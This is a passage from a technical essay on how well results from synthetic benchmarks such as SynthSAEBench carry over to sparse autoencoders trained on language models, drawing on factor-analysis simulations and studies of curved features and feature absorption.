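Minor factors do more harm than unique parts because they affect many tests, which adds accidental correlations. Under the paper's formula, the minor parts of two tests typically correlate at about 0.14, positively or negatively, before a later adjustment that makes most loadings positive. If minor factors supply 70% of the variance, they shift the correlation between two tests by about 0.1, while the major factors, which supply the other 30%, can contribute at most 0.3.

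Tucker and colleagues used three versions of the model. The "formal" version has no minor factors, so the data fit the factor model exactly. The "middle" version splits the variance left over from the major factors equally between minor factors and unique parts, and the "simulation" version gives all of it to minor factors. They combined these versions with three or seven major factors and with three ranges for the major factors' share of the variance (20–40%, 20–80% and 60–80%). They made three correlation matrices for each of the 18 combinations, for a total of 54, each covering 20 tests.

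They extracted factors from every matrix by three methods. The first keeps the 1s on the diagonal of the matrix, as principal component analysis does. The second replaces each 1 with the share of that test's variance that the other tests predict. The third rescales the matrix so that every test has the same amount of variance that the other tests don't predict. To score the extracted factors, they rotated them and the true factors to match as closely as possible and took the squared cosine similarity of each matched pair.

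The hardest condition had seven major factors that supplied only 20–40% of the variance. These are the average scores for the second method, with seven factors extracted:

| Version | Best-matched dimension | Fourth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.9997 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| Middle | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.329 |
| Simulation | 0.988 | 0.765 | 0.004 |

Testing on the formal version alone would have suggested that factor analysis can recover all seven dimensions. With minor factors, it recovered the strongest dimensions well but did not recover the weakest at all.

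The comparison between methods also changed. When the major factors' share ranged from 20% to 80%, the scores for the seventh dimension in the formal version were 0.57 for the first method, 0.93 for the second and 0.92 for the third. In the simulation version they were 0.30, 0.22 and 0.07. These scores are too low for their order to mean much, but the second and third methods, the two corrections, no longer had a large advantage.

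Even a correct theorem could mislead. The statistician Louis Guttman had proved lower bounds on the number of common factors. For three strong major factors, his stronger bound gave 3 in the formal version, 8 in the middle version and 12 in the simulation version. The bound was still valid, since minor factors are also common factors, but it no longer indicated the number of major factors, which the researcher wanted to know.

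Tucker and colleagues also matched each true factor separately to the best direction among the extracted factors, but this score understated some of the error. In one simulated matrix, the worst-matched of the seven true factors still scored 0.68, even though the extracted factors lacked one of the seven dimensions entirely. Several true factors had nearly the same best match, which can also happen in tests of SAEs that average scores over features.

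Tucker and colleagues graded the results by eye. No condition with three major factors received less than a B, but grades for those with seven ranged from A+ to D. They concluded that good data analysis cannot make up for a badly designed study. They also acknowledged that they had not solved the "ultimate validity problem", because nobody knew how closely the simulated matrices resembled real ones. They justified including minor factors by arguing that such influences seem a sensible description of the world.

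SynthSAEBench-16k has no equivalent of this setting. Its features can vary in correlation, tree depth and crowding, but every data vector is an exact sum of sparse features with fixed directions. The recommended SAE has no units for 12,288 of the features. These features disturb the SAE in roughly the way minor factors would, but they follow the same rules as the rest.

### When failure carries over

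Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on their benchmark has little hope on a real language model, because the benchmark satisfies the assumption on which SAEs rest. The argument has two premises:

1. The design fails on the synthetic data.
2. The real data are at least as hard as the synthetic data in every respect that affects this design.

An experiment can establish the first premise, but establishing the second requires knowledge of the real data. A dataset that satisfies the main assumption of SAEs can still be hard.

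One way the benchmark may be harder than a real model is that its features may overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that ten trillion random directions would have a mean maximum similarity below 0.1 in a space of 6,000 dimensions or more, which is about the width of a large language model's activations. The benchmark's figure is 0.15. If a language model's features point in random directions, an SAE trained on that model has less interference to deal with than one trained on the benchmark. If related concepts have overlapping directions instead, as in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word counts, the interference could be greater than in the benchmark, but some of it would also be useful.

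The number of active features may also make synthetic data harder than real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the firing rates by hand, and if a real model has fewer features active at once, its codes are easier to find. When they repeated the comparison with lower firing rates, the ranking of designs was broadly the same. In Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional data, however, changing only the spread of the firing rates reduced TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%.

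A third objection is that the recommended SAE has only a quarter as many units as there are features. With too few units, mixing features minimizes squared error, so an SAE may fail on the benchmark even if its encoder and training are perfect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models always have fewer units than there are true features, so this mixing is the problem to solve rather than a flaw in the test.

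This reply is a good reason to include the shortage, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is easier than a language model. In the benchmark, about nine of the 34 features active in a typical sample have no unit. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model, and if the missing features there are weaker or rarer, mixing will be less of a problem. The shortage also complicates Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the assumption of linear features. Their results do show that SAEs can fail even when features are linear. But part of that failure comes from having too few units, and the results cannot show how much more trouble non-linear features would cause. Training SAEs with 16,384 units on the same data would help separate the effect of the shortage from the other causes.

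The 100-dimensional data show why we need the second premise. BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed on these data, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider them the state of the art on language models. Their failure is poor evidence against using them on real activations, because the synthetic data had too few dimensions by the cautious rule from compressed sensing. A failure is also evidence only against the combination of a design and its training settings, since the settings can change which design does best.

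A single synthetic dataset can refute a general claim, however unrealistic the dataset is. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three features, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the true features. Refuting general claims is probably the most secure use of synthetic data, since it needs no assumption about what real activations are like. A counterexample shows that the proxy can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

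### How far success carries over

A success supports a weaker conclusion, that the method works on data similar to the generator's. The data must be similar in the properties that matter to the method, and these are often unknown until a test on different data reveals them. Conjecture's early success, for example, came from data with only two features per dimension and no correlations between features.

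*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which studies the whole set of units active for an input instead of single units, describes a toy-model result that did not carry over simply. In toy models, these sets combined like unions, so an input with two properties activated the units for both. If language models worked the same way, adding a compatible adjective to a noun should leave the noun's units on and switch on some more. In real SAEs, it often switched off many units that had been active. The toy result was correct, and overlapping sets did tend to belong to texts with related meanings, but the rule for combining them was different.

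Curved features are the best-studied structure that the usual generators leave out. Bhalla and colleagues found that these features affect a language model's behavior. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. A generator whose features are separate rays has no equivalent of the points between those averages.

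Such features also change which solution the training objective favours. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. They point out that if an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a curve with more units, it may do that instead of representing rarer features.

A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose n units are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and only the nearest unit is active for each point. The average squared error is then

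½ − (n / 4π) sin(2π/n)

This error is 0.050 for 8 units, 0.013 for 16 and 0.003 for 32. If the circle is present in 40% of samples, going from 8 to 16 units lowers the overall error by 0.015, or 0.0019 per extra unit. Using one unit for an ordinary feature of strength 1 lowers the error by roughly the feature's firing rate. Each extra unit on the circle therefore lowers the error more than a unit for a feature active less than 0.19% of the time. Going from 16 to 32 units lowers the error by only 0.00024 per extra unit, so using those units for most rare features would lower it more.

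Testing SAEs only on rays would not reveal this competition. Some rare features that an SAE can recover in a purely linear dataset would no longer get units if the data also contained a few common circles.

Bhalla and colleagues made synthetic data by adding up points from known shapes in 128 dimensions. SAEs with 512 units captured the shapes best when about four units were active per sample. With fewer active units, each shape was split among unrelated groups of units, and with more, many redundant units fired for the same point. SAEs for language models showed a mixture of compact groups and local pieces. So how well SAEs capture curved data also depends on sparsity, but the right level depends on the dimensions of the shapes as well as the number of concepts present.

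Besides curves, representations might be shaped like polytopes, which are solids with flat faces and corners. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention a hypothesis that the softmax operation inside a transformer, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, leads to these shapes. They hope to imitate this with a softer version of their rule that only one sibling can be active.

### Resemblance between synthetic and real results

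If a generator produces the same behaviour in SAEs as a language model does, this might show that the two kinds of data are alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report five patterns that SynthSAEBench shares with language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on scores of feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score badly on quality.
- SAE units detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
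- Allowing more active units raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally.

They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. How much the patterns support this depends on whether other generators would produce them too. For two rival accounts of the real data, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A after the evidence = odds before × P(patterns | A) / P(patterns | B)

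If both accounts make the patterns equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however many patterns there are.

Several of the five results would probably appear with almost any generator. A detector that fires more often tends to catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. Supervised probes train on labels, which SAEs lack. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well and Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly largely because of their designs.

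The better feature quality of Matryoshka SAEs is more informative, because it depends on what the features are like. But the benchmark includes hierarchies by design, and these cause the absorption that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark resembles a language model in other ways.

The patterns also depend on the training settings, not only on the generator. Two of the five disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same SynthSAEBench data with their own settings. Matryoshka SAEs had the worst recovery, and JumpReLU was clearly ahead of BatchTopK at an L0 of 20.

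Dorrell gives a further reason for caution, since he derives several oddities of real SAEs from the training objective with few assumptions about the data. For example, Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that units active on 10–50% of inputs in SAEs for Gemma 2 come in pairs with opposite directions. Since Dorrell derives this pairing from the objective, it may not reveal anything about how the model stores common concepts.

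Dorrell shows that any single varying quantity can produce such a pair, without superposition or a large set of sparse features. Suppose the data lie on a line, and an SAE reconstructs each value x from an offset b and nonnegative units. With perfect reconstruction, the total strength needed is the average of |x − b|, which is smallest when b is the median. Values above and below the median then need units pointing in opposite directions. If more than half of the values equal the minimum, the median is also the minimum, so one unit is enough.

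Curved features can account for other familiar problems. Bhalla and colleagues argue that several sets of units can cover the same curve equally well, which would explain why separate training runs learn different features. They also suggest that changing a single unit often steers a model badly because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Generators with straight features offer other explanations for the disagreement between runs, such as a shortage of units, so we cannot tell from the disagreement alone which explanation is right.

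Absorption can produce a pattern that looks specific to curves, in which units point in similar directions but never fire together. On a circle with eight evenly spaced units, neighbours have a similarity of 0.71, and they never fire together if only one unit is active at a time. With absorption, the pattern appears when two children that never occur together have each absorbed their parent. Their units then point along p + c₁ and p + c₂, where p is the parent's direction and c₁ and c₂ are the children's. If these three directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the two units have a similarity of 0.5.

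We can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the whole group. The siblings all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, while the similarities between units on the circle range from 0.71 through 0 to −1. Researchers could look for this difference in real SAEs using Bhalla and colleagues' method, which groups units by how their activity depends on one another.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose generalising this idea by building generators for rival hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. Resemblance would then be much stronger evidence, provided the comparison focuses on behaviour that differs between the generators.

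Researchers can also compare synthetic activations with real ones directly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) builds synthetic activations from the units of an SAE in three ways. The simplest takes the strengths of the units active for a real input and assigns them to randomly chosen units. The second also matches how often the chosen units normally fire, and the third reproduces the similarities between their directions as well. The study then compares how closely each kind behaves like real activations. If adding a property brings the synthetic activations closer to real ones, a generator should probably include it. But all three methods use directions that an SAE has learned, so they cannot supply structure that the SAE missed.

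### Safeguards

The most useful precaution is to vary the generator, ideally moving away from the method's assumptions in small steps, as Tucker and colleagues did. For SAEs, researchers could gradually bend each ray into an arc, or add a growing share of non-sparse variance, and record where recovery begins to fail. A result that holds only when the data fit the method's assumptions exactly would deserve little trust.

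Smaller changes to the generator can also affect the result. In Chanin's audit, sparse probing had a reassuringly weak correlation with MCC (+0.23) on features that the SAEs were not supposed to represent. The correlation rose to +0.73 when he made features fire 1.5 times as often, and to +0.67 when he made their strengths vary more. Chanin suggests that frequent features become detectable through units for other, correlated features. The exact figures are uncertain because each variant had only nine SAEs, including the oracle and the damaged ones, but the weak correlation may only hold for one setting of the generator.

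Every score also needs an oracle and a chance level next to it. Where both exist, researchers can rescale the score so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect answer:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (oracle − chance)

The MCCs of Chanin's trained SAEs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Rescaled so that chance (about 0.15) is 0 and the oracle is 1, they range from roughly 0.48 to 0.75. Real data has no oracle, but a random model can still serve as a baseline. In automated interpretability, one SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.79, while an SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.69 and guessing would score 0.5.

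Researchers should fix the settings before they see which model performs best. Spurious correlation removal, one of the scores in the audit, trains a classifier internally, and changing that classifier's batch size from the standard 16 to 64 lowered the score's rank correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54. Someone free to choose the batch size, the number of units to switch off and the cut-off for a match could make the same score look good or bad. Likewise, if researchers tune the training settings of one design to the benchmark but not those of its rivals, the comparison partly measures the tuning.

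At least one test should deliberately break the method's assumptions. The method will probably fail, and the test should check whether there is any warning sign when it does. A method that returns confident, stable and wrong answers on such data is risky to use where nobody can check them. A violation of Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary is one possible sign that a dictionary no longer suits the data. The GPT-2-small SAE that met the pairwise conditions on its training data, English web text, also met them on English Wikipedia, but violated them on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

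Finally, a synthetic result should lead to a prediction that researchers can check on a real model without knowing its true features. In the work on feature hedging, toy models implied that adding units to a trained SAE should remove part of the mixture from the original units, and the same happened in SAEs for language models. The method for finding L0 from decoder similarity also began with toy data, and its estimate for Gemma-2-2B agreed with sparse probing.

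Such a check is most informative if researchers write down the prediction first and a rival generator leads to a different one. The five patterns on SynthSAEBench were not predicted in advance, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew them from language models. Researchers could still test the benchmark this way by ranking several new SAE designs on it, publishing the ranking, and only then training the designs on a language model. They would need a language-model score reliable enough to rank similar designs, and few scores in Chanin's audit were that reliable.
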